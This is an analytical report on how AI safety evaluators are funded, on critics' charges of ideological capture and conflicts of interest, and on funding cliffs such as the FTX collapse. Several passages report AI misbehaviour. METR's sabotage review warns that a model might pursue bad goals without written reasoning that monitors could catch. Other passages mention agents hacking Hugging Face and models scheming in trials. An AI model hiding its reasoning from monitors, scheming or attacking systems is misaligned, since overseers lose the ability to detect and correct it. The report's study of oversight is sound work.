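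Only about 15 of the 186 release reports from developers (8%) mentioned the people who label data and moderate content. Reporting on environmental impact fell from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, though the earlier figure covers only four models. Reporting on bias also declined, but less steadily, averaging 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third.

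Reuel and colleagues scored how fully each source reported its evaluations, so a detailed account of a poor test could still score 3. They also left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute because those dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity. The study therefore can't show how philanthropic money affects coverage. But the reason for leaving those reports out confirms that some of the groups with the best access to unreleased models work on other questions.

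### Developers, funders or the evaluators themselves?

Much of the gap is due to developers. Only they know how much electricity a training run used or what they paid data labellers, so even a well-funded outsider could find out very little. In September 2025 the researchers interviewed ten representatives of companies and nonprofits that build models. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said their organisation was playing down bias because of the political climate. Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad.

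Donors have little to do with whether environmental impact and bias get tested. If Coefficient began paying for environmental evaluations, evaluators would still need data that companies prefer to keep private. But outsiders can test for bias by using a model, and many researchers already do so without money from the main AI safety funders. This is why third-party coverage of bias is much better than the developers' own.

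Funders probably have more influence over which risks get tested where researchers lack good methods. According to the study, reporting on privacy and labour is thin partly because methods are missing, and an interviewee described designing new ones as incredibly time-consuming. Open Philanthropy faced a similar gap in 2023, when almost no benchmarks measured whether AI agents could do serious damage. It spent $25 million to address this, and governments were using some of the results within about a year. A comparable donor could presumably do the same for privacy.

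Evaluators' own convictions are another explanation for their focus on catastrophic risk. METR does not list Coefficient as a supporter, yet it studies many of the same dangers that Coefficient pays others to study. If Coefficient's money kept evaluators focused on catastrophic risk, we would expect METR to have moved further from the subject. The comparison is imperfect because METR takes money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and from Longview's pooled funds, which also focus on catastrophic risk. But METR's staff work on the risk of losing control of AI because they think it is the most important problem, and they would probably turn down a large grant to study data labelling.

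However, someone else would take that grant and might build an organisation as large as METR. So funders seem to have more influence over which evaluators exist and how big they become than over what any one evaluator believes. METR's staff inside Anthropic might be well placed to ask about energy use or moderators' pay, but no evaluator devoted to those subjects has comparable access. Such an evaluator is unlikely to appear without a funder willing to support it for years.

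### The blind spots of the people who choose

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving admitted that it and Good Ventures held a concentrated share of the funding and had blind spots. It said, for example, that it had been slow to recognise that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and was "now playing catch-up". It was glad that another fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been supporting such research in the meantime. Good Ventures also declines some projects that Coefficient considers outstanding, and Coefficient said these might include certain conservative policy groups.

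Coefficient estimated that it could typically direct an outside donor to projects two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants that Good Ventures makes. The estimate comes from a fundraising appeal, and part of the advantage reflects the value of having varied donors, not better projects. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, relying on one main donor leaves some of the best projects without money. The blind spots that Coefficient described all concerned how to reduce catastrophic risk, not whether it was right to focus on catastrophe.

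The grantmakers' backgrounds may help explain what they miss. In 2025 the head of an advocacy group looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five institutions, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and found no one who had made grants at a mainstream foundation. One person had spent a decade in a senior fundraising job, three had worked for a few years at ordinary nonprofits, and two had briefly held unrelated jobs at mainstream charities. The others had learned grantmaking within effective altruism, worked mainly on other causes or were new to grantmaking. The advocate also counted about four people with an academic outlook for every one with a background in political advocacy, and argued that such teams would naturally feel more comfortable funding research.

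Several of these funders had declined to fund the critic's group, so the critic had a reason to find fault with them. The census also relied on online profiles and one person's classification of careers, and Coefficient has hired many people since. A grantmaker who understands AI may be better at choosing technical evaluators than one who has spent twenty years at a conventional foundation. The census is better evidence that the grantmakers are alike than that they choose badly. Still, people with similar careers are likely to overlook similar things, so the field benefits less from having several funders if they all hire from the same small community.

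### The complaint that evaluators are too timid

Some campaigners object that evaluators say too little about human extinction. One searched evaluators' websites for the word "extinction" and found two results for METR, one for Apollo Research and none for the UK's AI Security Institute. This critic, who advises a group campaigning for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), urges donors to support that kind of work instead of evaluators.

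The critic mainly argues that evaluations achieve little unless the law forces companies to act on the results. The critic also thinks that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because companies may carry on until somebody shows that a model is dangerous. In the critic's view, companies should have to prove their research is safe before they continue it.

This objection applies directly to the 2025 call. An if-then commitment lets a developer proceed until a test shows that its model has crossed a threshold. Open Philanthropy supported this particular approach to policy by paying for the tests it requires, although people with other views can use the same benchmarks. A funder that wanted an immediate halt would have less use for better measurements of what the next model can do.

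Defenders of evaluation reject the claim that evaluations are useless without laws, arguing that legislators can't require tests nobody has invented. The European Union's code of practice for advanced models now calls for external evaluation of the most serious risks, which would have been hard to ask for if no outside evaluators had existed. This is a good answer, but it doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof until laws are in place.

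Evaluators probably don't avoid the word "extinction" for fear of offending donors, since Open Philanthropy itself wrote about threats to billions of lives in the document inviting them to apply. Scientific caution may be part of the reason, because a test of hacking skill doesn't support any conclusion about human extinction. Fear of losing access to models may be a bigger reason. The critic reports that insiders said they could not publicly oppose AI companies without losing access, but METR has published criticism of Anthropic, so this is not always true.

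Funding seems to limit how many groups call for a halt to AI development. Open Philanthropy told one advocacy group that it set an especially high bar for organisations that lobby, partly because donations to them get less favourable tax treatment. Evaluators may be glad to leave campaigning to others, because a developer would be less likely to give access to a group that demands an end to its work.

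### Did the early funders choose well?

The best defence of these funders is that they paid for work on dangers few others took seriously, several of which have since become real. Open Philanthropy supported Redwood Research's work on controlling AI agents that might resist control, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute now work on the same problem. Open Philanthropy also called for better tests of cyberattacks in early 2025, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days. The call also emphasised automated AI research, which METR later found was speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably.

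Biology is a similar case. In a survey, forecasters and subject experts estimated that if AI matched top virologists on certain laboratory troubleshooting tests, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028. Within months, leading models had some of those abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 then reached the company's "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical misuse.

These cases show that the funders were right to expect dangerous abilities, although the catastrophes that worried them most have not happened. But Coefficient chose most of the examples itself, and a fair record would include the grants that led nowhere. Evaluators are also more likely to find the dangers they look for. If donors had spent as much on detecting privacy leaks, the list of confirmed early warnings might be different.

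The funders could answer that donors should fund work that others won't. Companies already test for offensive content because it embarrasses them, and academics already study bias. That argument was strong when hardly anyone else would pay for tests of catastrophic risk, because the money added new tests without taking much away from other subjects. It is weaker now that Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 and encourages grantees to offer competitive salaries to attract the best researchers, some of whom would otherwise have studied AI's other harms.

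## Are evaluators captured by a shared ideology?

Many of the people who choose which evaluators to fund came to AI safety through effective altruism, and so did many of the evaluators. Critics call this ideological capture and argue that evaluators lose their independent judgement because they share the outlook of their funders or of the companies they test.

The accusation of ideological capture combines three claims, and critics often treat evidence for one as proof of the others. The first is that evaluators and funders share beliefs, above all that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Career histories and mission statements can establish this.

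Another claim is that these beliefs distort evaluators' judgement. To show this, someone would have to find that evaluators draw conclusions that competent people with different beliefs would have good reason to reject given the same evidence, which a list of former employers can't establish.

Critics also claim that outsiders won't trust evaluators who have such ties. That could be true even if every finding is sound. Evidence for this claim would come from how voters, legislators and courts treat the findings.

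### Careers, friendships and a shared office

In the first of two essays on the subject, Bak-Coleman traced people's careers as well as funding. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman considers Hedley's path fairly typical but does not say how many people who work at evaluators have followed a similar one.

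Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry. BP and Shell would be the companies, and a charity called something like "Carboniferous Giving" would fund evaluators with a name like "Cleaner Futures". Few people would consider those evaluators independent, whatever their intentions. Bak-Coleman doesn't accuse any individual of bias, and the claim is mainly about trust.

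Gyges is more concerned with friendships, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that accountants would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, or if their managers had lived with or dated the client's managers. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic by that standard.

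Gyges also argues that METR is too small to check Anthropic, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's several thousand, and that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them. Gyges ranks this lack of authority as the least serious problem and the lack of independence as the most serious. But it is much easier to show that METR lacks authority than to establish whether friendship has softened any of its reports. Anthropic could have vetoed one of METR's reviews this year, and no law would have stopped it.

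### The charge of a partisan expert class

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a more political accusation, that evaluators are part of "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who want to oversee AI companies. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, compares the growth of AI safety to the earlier growth of what it calls the censorship industry. In its account, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, philanthropists pay for journalism about them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators and regulators more power.

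Its main example of someone who moved from governing speech to governing AI is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 Ovadya sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of alternatives to banning or restoring Donald Trump's account, such as delaying posts by seven days. In 2023 OpenAI appointed Ovadya to a committee that advised on grants for public participation in setting rules for AI. This does link the two fields, but helping to select those grants is different from testing models for dangerous abilities.

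The foundation offers weak evidence about METR. It objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Opinions about immigration have no obvious bearing on whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. Federal funding is also poor evidence of partisanship, since both parties have controlled the government.

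Bass (2026) similarly alleges an "ideological monoculture" whose members move between organisations that depend on Anthropic's success. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses effective altruist funders of using the language of safety to control what AI systems may say. The fear is understandable, because anyone who defines "safe" for a system that answers millions of people's questions could influence what those people read. But the evaluators discussed here mostly test for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and seldom test what a chatbot says about politics.

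### The complaint from people who want a halt

Some of the harshest critics are at least as worried about AI as the evaluators are. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, sets out three conditions for independence. It says evaluators should have a different culture from AI companies, or they will share the companies' blind spots. Most of their friends should work outside these companies, or evaluators will want their reports to look reasonable to friends who work there. Evaluators should also not expect to work for AI companies later, because criticizing the companies could then damage their careers.

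The adviser argues that the main evaluators fail all three. METR's chief executive once worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire. Government bodies have the same problem. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and the head of safety at its American counterpart once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. The adviser concludes that evaluators are subordinate to the companies and help with their public relations.

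Holly Elmore of PauseAI US goes further and accuses Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests. The ControlAI adviser mainly blames evaluators' dependence on AI companies for access, so campaigners for a halt disagree about the funders' role.

### Where the critics contradict one another

The critics agree that the ties are extensive. They disagree about what the ties do to evaluators' findings.

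| Critic | Main tie | Expected effect on findings |
|---|---|---|
| Bak-Coleman | Shared staff and donors | Unspecified; the public can't be confident in them |
| Gyges | Friendships with Anthropic's staff | Too lenient on Anthropic |
| Foundation for Freedom Online | Politics and a wish to control AI | Danger exaggerated |
| Bass | Dependence on Anthropic's success | Danger exaggerated, to Anthropic's benefit |
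| *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* | Culture, friends and careers shared with developers | Danger understated |

The critics also disagree about how much power evaluators have. Foundation for Freedom Online fears that evaluators could help decide which AI systems anyone may build or use. Gyges and the ControlAI adviser complain that evaluators can't stop a company from doing anything. Gyges and the adviser are right about the present, since METR works at Anthropic by invitation. The foundation mostly worries about proposals to make such evaluators compulsory.

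Bak-Coleman and the ControlAI adviser both object to the revolving door but disagree about the belief that evaluators share. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims", while the adviser thinks evaluators should give that warning much more loudly. Evaluators who followed either critic's advice about what to say would confirm the other's suspicions.

Being attacked from both sides doesn't show that an evaluator is doing something right, because it could be making both mistakes at once. Belief in catastrophic risk might lead it to overestimate the danger from AI in general, while friendships at Anthropic might lead it to trust that company's precautions too much. In a report about Anthropic, the two errors would partly cancel out, and the report could look balanced by accident.

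### How much do evaluators and funders have in common?

METR openly says that AI systems will probably be able to do most of what people can do eventually, and that humanity could lose control of them. It wants to provide early warnings so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. In a description of METR for potential recruits, the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown says METR's staff are "united by a deep care for AI safety" and want their research to be grounded and useful.

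People have disagreed about how many of METR's staff came from the AI safety community. In an online exchange, one commenter recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been involved in the field for four to eight years. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, replied that only two or three employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety immediately before METR hired them. Both counts could be roughly right, because a student who attended AI safety fellowships for years and then joined METR would appear only in the commenter's count. The commenter's count is more relevant here, since people can absorb a community's outlook without holding a technical job in it.

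METR has also hired people from funders. Two recruits came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient): Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI there from at least 2018, and a former chief of staff. A third had spent seven years at Longview, whose pooled funds support METR. METR does not list Coefficient as a donor, but some METR staff learned to think about AI risk while working there.

Barnes argued that METR had not taken much talent from the AI safety field, and contrasted it with Anthropic, naming about thirty people there who had spent years on AI safety at other organisations. The comparison also shows that the outlook METR shares with its funders is common inside Anthropic, which METR evaluates.

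Much of this community meets at Constellation in Berkeley. According to The Impact Job's *All Employers*, a directory for job seekers, Constellation hosts more than 200 people a week from dozens of organisations, including companies, universities and governments. Dozens of people from its programmes have taken safety jobs at METR, Redwood, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British and American government institutes. Constellation presents this as an achievement, which it is for training researchers, but it also means that evaluators may have been on the same programme as the people whose work they review.

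The claim that evaluators and funders share beliefs is therefore well supported, at least for METR. But people who share a belief about the danger can still disagree about policy. The ControlAI adviser, who says they belong to the same community and who fears the same catastrophe, wants donors to stop funding evaluators.

### Why the overlap is hard to avoid

One reader of the ControlAI adviser's essay replied that expertise is scarce, and that American financial regulators also hire from Wall Street because people without finance experience are less likely to understand it. The reader called the essay's list of connections guilt by association and thought critics should point to specific bad decisions instead.

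This explains well why evaluators hire former OpenAI researchers, but it explains less well why evaluators share an office with companies' staff or why so many of them come from effective altruism. Computer security and statistics are large fields, and most people in them have no connection to that movement. They may need months to learn how to test AI agents, but evaluators could train some of them, and having a few outsiders on each team would make it less likely that everyone overlooks the same thing.

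A second reply is that support for METR now comes from well beyond effective altruism. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, both large, long-established foundations with many other causes. They presumably looked at METR before funding it and decided that its ties were acceptable. This is modest evidence against the claim that outsiders won't trust METR. It is weaker evidence about what METR's staff believe, because a new funder doesn't change their views on AI.

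### Do shared beliefs distort the findings?

Beliefs can affect a conclusion without anyone being dishonest. Suppose two reviewers read the same evidence about a model. Before reading it, one thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and the other thinks there is a 1% chance. They agree that the evidence is five times as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Under Bayes' rule, each reviewer should multiply the odds of danger by five:

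- The first reviewer's odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of 36%.
- The second reviewer's odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of 5%.

The first reviewer might want to delay the release and the second might not, although neither misread anything. The first reviewer's judgement is distorted only if 10% was an unreasonable starting point, and the report on the model doesn't show whether it was. If ten evaluators all start from 10%, they will agree with one another, and readers could easily mistake their agreement for ten independent confirmations.

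In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage, METR assessed 16 of Anthropic's claims, agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. An earlier version of the review had listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic revised its report in response to many of them. The final version listed 3 significant problems and 9 minor ones. These criticisms weigh against seeing METR's agreement as evidence of a cosy relationship, as a critic might.

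Most of those 12 remaining objections were that Anthropic's case for safety was weaker than it appeared, and none was that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. METR thought, for example, that the model might have learned in training to pursue bad goals without writing down any reasoning about them, which Anthropic's monitoring of its written reasoning would miss.

METR also checked what Anthropic told it. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it may teach a model to hide its real reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

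Other checks were less thorough, and METR disclosed their limits. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers, to find out whether their accounts matched, but had interviewed only one by the time it published the review. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model.

Defenders of evaluators argue that people who fear a catastrophe will be harder on a company that might cause one. The review fits that argument, and so do METR's later reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports, in which METR was also more worried than the company was.

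Foundation for Freedom Online, which thinks evaluators exaggerate, would also expect roughly this record. The findings alone don't show whether an evaluator is appropriately strict or too alarmed. But they are evidence against the simplest version of Gyges's worry, that METR's staff would go easy on their friends.

A shared outlook may mainly affect which questions evaluators accept. Anthropic's sabotage report considered nine ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, and METR agreed that low risk in all nine would mean low risk of sabotage overall. METR may well be right, but it and Anthropic think about sabotage in similar terms, and a reviewer from industrial safety or fraud investigation might have proposed a tenth way. The review was also designed to cover only sabotage, so it could not have shown whether METR would notice other kinds of harm.

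Evaluators may also exaggerate for reasons unrelated to ideology. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results about what a model can do attract journalists, and that developers benefit too, because the same results show that their models are capable. A finding that a model schemed in 1% of trials makes nearly as good a headline as a finding that it schemed in 50%. An evaluator with no connection to effective altruism would have the same incentive to exaggerate.

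Evaluators can be too gentle on AI companies even if they don't share the companies' beliefs. One alignment researcher thought the main obstacles to criticising AI companies were confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over colleagues and collaborators, and a wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

The test suggested earlier for donor influence, in which two evaluators assess the same confidential file, could also check whether ideology distorts METR's work. METR would write one assessment and sceptics about catastrophic risk would write the other. If they disagreed mostly about their starting assumptions, readers could choose between those assumptions. If METR's staff had misread evidence that the sceptics read correctly, that would be the first direct sign of distortion. No evaluator has published such a comparison.

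### Independent in fact and in appearance

The accounting profession has long required auditors to be independent in fact and in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if nothing compromises their judgement, and in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all the relevant facts would believe that nothing does. The profession requires both because nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind, and investors get little use from an honest opinion they have good reason to doubt.

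Public research funders apply a similar principle. UKRI is Britain's main research funder, and its *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors reviewers and panellists* says it is vital that people who assess grant applications are seen to be impartial. It adds that a conflict of interest "does not imply wrongdoing". Assessors must disclose a conflict and then remove or manage it.

This distinction resolves part of the dispute between critics and defenders. METR's critical reports are evidence that it is independent in fact, but they don't make it independent in appearance, because a reader who learns that METR and Anthropic staff are friends may still wonder how a report would have differed if they weren't. Bak-Coleman's map is good evidence of a problem with appearances, but it gives little reason to think any finding is wrong.

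METR has adopted a form of the appearance test. Under its policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff must list every potential conflict of interest among the people working on an assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read the full list would have "materially less trust in the assessment." METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest.

METR applies the test to itself, which is a weakness. People who have spent years in a small community may not realise how strange its habits look from outside, so they are badly placed to guess what a reasonable stranger would think. A regulator can overrule an accounting firm that gets this wrong. Gyges suggests that METR should hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result, so that at least someone outside METR would apply the test.

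METR also discloses social ties only in general terms. It says that some staff have friends at AI companies, but not whether those staff worked on a particular report. The October 2025 sabotage review does not mention social ties. METR could say how many of a report's contributors have close ties to the company without naming anyone or describing their private lives.

Other evaluators publish less on the subject. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but has no rule about friends, partners or former colleagues. Bak-Coleman finds a similar gap in the evaluators' shared disclosure standard.

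A strict rule about friendships would be hard to follow. Suppose that 30% of the qualified people in the field have a close friend or former housemate at Anthropic. If an evaluator chose six of them at random, the chance that none had such a tie would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%. It could deliberately choose six people without ties, but it would have to pass over some of its best people, and a small evaluator might not have six others. Embedding evaluators in Anthropic's offices makes the problem worse, since six people who work there for a year will probably make friends with the staff.

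### Has the charge had consequences?

No government is publicly known to have excluded an evaluator, cancelled a contract or opened an inquiry because of the evaluator's ideology. There is no public sign that Congress has begun the investigation Bass called for.

Officials have mostly become more willing to work with evaluators. METR receives income from British and European government bodies and has a place on California's Cybersecurity Task Force. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Trump administration would probably not have sponsored that promise if it had accepted the accusation that evaluators are a partisan expert class.

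Several American states also passed laws in 2026 on independent verification, an idea that Kalkar and colleagues say has support from both parties. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit of catastrophic risks. California will certify organisations that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, though it does not require developers to use them. Connecticut will select up to five organisations for a pilot. An Ohio bill would license verifiers that can show they are independent of the AI industry.

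These laws could eventually give the criticism practical effect. A state agency judging whether METR is independent will have to decide whether friendships count, and a rejected competitor or an unhappy developer could challenge that decision in court. So far, no agency has published such a decision.

Public opinion gives the critics little support yet. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the idea. But people can like the idea of independent experts without trusting METR. A better survey would describe METR's work to all respondents, tell half of them about its staff's friendships and shared office, and compare how much each half trusted its findings.

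The closest thing to documented political damage came from a financial conflict of interest rather than ideology. Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety researcher, helped draft California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, while he was involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Leicht writes that Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but that the bill had arguably already lost a good deal of support because of it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and gave other reasons.

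Leicht expected opponents of regulation to use the same tactic against nonprofits, because the donors who fund evaluators often also fund the groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations. A hostile legislator can see this as paying one group to create work for another. Foundation for Freedom Online and Bass have since made much the same accusation. Leicht proposes separating the people who carry out evaluations from those who campaign to make them compulsory.

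Kalkar and colleagues also want lawmakers to decide which risks need regulation, and verifiers only to test for those risks. An evaluator's opinions about extinction would then have less influence on what it tested. But lawmakers will need advice on which risks are serious, and for the most advanced models, many of the people who can advise them already work for evaluators, developers or the foundations that fund AI safety.

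## What happens when a large funder stops paying?

An evaluator can lose its income even if no donor objects to its findings or its staff's beliefs, because a foundation may change its priorities, lose money on its investments or fail. The evaluator then faces a funding cliff, a sudden large fall in income. Many AI safety groups faced one in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

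### The FTX collapse

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the biggest donors in effective altruism. His FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund in late February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to an FTX Future Fund update (2022). Of these, 76 were for AI, totaling $20 million. SecureBio, which now tests AI models for biological dangers, received $1.2 million to hire several key staff.

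On 10 November the fund's team resigned. Fortune (2022) quoted their open letter, which apologised that the fund would probably be unable to honour many promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Some grantees never received the money, and others worried about having to give it back. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarising a Reuters report, described university researchers in both positions, some of whom were trying to repay their grants before a court ordered them to. Individuals were especially vulnerable. Of the 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000, and many of those supported a single student or researcher with no reserves.

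Bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to reclaim some payments the company made before it failed, a process called clawback. Payments from the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing are often the easiest to recover. The estate can also pursue older payments if the company was already insolvent and received nothing of similar value in return. A charity usually gives nothing of similar value for a gift, so it has a weak defence even if it knew nothing about any fraud.

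FTX's estate pursued several grantees. In October 2023 it sought a subpoena for information about at least $6.5 million that FTX had transferred to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford University had agreed to return all its FTX gifts, which the estate put at about $5.5 million. Effective Ventures Foundation USA agreed to settle the estate's claims against it. A commenter on a post by the forum user habryka thought the charity had probably concluded that it had no workable defence for the payments it received in 2022.

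The Alignment Research Center (ARC), METR's former parent, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) said that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if not legally, and that ARC intended to return it. ARC set that amount aside until the bankruptcy became clearer, and returned the grant in 2024, minus legal and administrative costs. It had said it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got all their money back. FTX won court approval to repay its customers in full in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024), but ARC either returned the grant anyway or had already done so.

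ARC called the decision to return its FTX grant straightforward because it had spent little of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants and had worse prospects of raising more. Open Philanthropy's second grant to ARC, made in the month FTX collapsed, was for the same sum as the FTX grant. Its description doesn't mention FTX, so this may be a coincidence. If the grant was a replacement, ARC avoided a sudden loss of funding by relying more on the field's largest funder.

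### How the largest funder responded

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but within days of FTX's collapse it paused most new grants for AI, biosecurity and the effective altruism community. It expected FTX's former grantees to ask it for money, and expected to turn down a larger share of applicants as a result. It kept its existing promises, continued to consider urgent requests, and funded its core grantees where a gap in funding would seriously disrupt their work. A separate notice, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, invited groups that had lost FTX money to apply.

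The pause ended around the turn of the year. In Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Holden Karnofsky explained that staff had set a higher bar by ranking nearly all the relevant grants from the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funds had made, and working out what the foundation could afford if its money had to last 20 to 50 years. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grants, by value, would clearly have passed the new bar, and another 30% would have passed under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best estimate was 55% overall.

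FTX's failure therefore threatened even groups it had never funded. An evaluator funded entirely by Open Philanthropy could lose its grant to stronger applicants that had lost their FTX funding. Karnofsky expected to discontinue more grants than usual, although he said Open Philanthropy tried to give organisations time to plan. He also expected the foundation's total spending on these causes to stay level or rise.

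*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the collapse of FTX in 2022 removed about $32 million a year from AI safety. Coefficient Giving expects to make around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, about thirty times that amount, according to its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. FTX was a new funder, and an older and larger one was still there to help when it collapsed. If Coefficient stopped paying, the other main philanthropic funders together could not come close to replacing its grants.

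### Redwood Research's missing revenue

Redwood Research's reported revenue fell much more steeply, from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* opens with this fall and treats it as a sign of how fragile the field's funding is. Redwood's tax returns, summarised in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, confirm both figures but also show why they are misleading.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
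|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,904,248 | $2,341,569 | $11,562,679 |
| 2022 | $12,049,894 | $12,759,191 | $10,853,382 |
| 2023 | $10,036,347 | $12,590,834 | $8,298,895 |
| 2024 | $22,060 | $2,922,498 | $6,497,522 |

American accounting rules generally require a charity to record an unconditional promise as revenue when the donor makes it, even if the payments will arrive over several years. If a foundation promises an evaluator $30 million over three years, and the evaluator spends $10 million a year, the evaluator reports $30 million in revenue in the first year and none in the next two. Its accounts show a $20 million surplus and then two $10 million deficits, although its work and its funder's support have not changed.

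The returns don't show which of Redwood's grants covered several years, but Redwood clearly received money well before spending it. In 2021, its revenue was almost six times its spending. Over the four years, its annual revenue averaged $9.0 million and its annual spending $7.7 million, so 2024 was very different from the average year.

The way grants are booked only partly explains Redwood's figures for 2024. Redwood recorded just $9,659 in contributions that year, so no large donor made it a new unconditional promise. Its spending also fell by 77%. But four of its technical staff left during 2023, when it still reported $10 million in revenue, so the low revenue of 2024 can't have caused their departures. Redwood had also been running Constellation, the shared research centre, and its 2022 return lists a head of Constellation operations. Much of the fall in spending probably came from Constellation's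 move into a separate organisation.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also describes Redwood as burning through its assets, which fell from $12.0 million to $6.6 million. Its debts fell by about two-thirds of that amount, so its net assets (assets minus debts) fell by only $1.8 million in 2024.

An organisation's runway is how long its reserves would last at its current deficit. At the end of 2024, Redwood had a runway of about 27 months, assuming it received no new income, kept spending at its 2024 rate and could spend all its net assets. Coefficient's next grant came within eleven months. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts the grant at $36,566,000, which is more than Redwood's revenue for the previous four years combined. If Redwood books the whole grant in 2025, its reported revenue will rise more than 1,600-fold that year and could fall almost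 to nothing again in 2026.

Redwood does depend on Coefficient, however. If the roughly $25 million in earlier grants that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counted all arrived between 2021 and 2024, Coefficient supplied about 70% of Redwood's revenue in those years. Redwood was at least well placed to know its funder's plans, because its board included Karnofsky until November 2023 and Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, until August 2024.

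### How long would the reserves last?

The runway in years is

R = C / (S − I)

where C is the evaluator's reserves, S is its yearly spending and I is the yearly income it still has.

An evaluator that spends $20 million a year, takes in the same amount and holds $10 million in reserve would run a deficit of $14 million a year if it lost a funder that provided 70% of its income. Without spending cuts, its reserves would last about 9 months. If the funder had provided only 30%, the deficit would be $6 million a year and the reserves would last 20 months.

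The evaluator's other donors may also cut back at the same time. The table shows what happens if its remaining income halves.

| Funder lost | Other income | Yearly deficit | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of budget | Unchanged | $6M | 20 months |
| 30% of budget | Halves | $13M | 9 months |
| 70% of budget | Unchanged | $14M | 9 months |
| 70% of budget | Halves | $17M | 7 months |

The additional drop in other income shortens the more concentrated evaluator's runway by less than two months, because it had little other income to lose. It shortens the better-diversified evaluator's runway by almost eleven months, leaving it about as badly off as if it had lost a funder that provided 70% of its income. Having several donors protects an evaluator much less if they all run short of money at the same time.

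These figures assume the evaluator keeps spending at the same rate. If it lost the 70% funder and immediately cut its spending by a quarter, its runway would rise from 9 months to 13. To survive indefinitely without new money, it would have to cut spending by 70%, which would mean dismissing most of its staff.

Reserves can also be smaller than they look. Donors may have restricted some of the money to particular projects, and net assets can include promised grants that have not yet arrived. A clawback would be worse than an ordinary withdrawal, because the evaluator would lose past income as well as future income. If the evaluator in the example also had to repay $2 million, its runway would fall from 9 months to 7.

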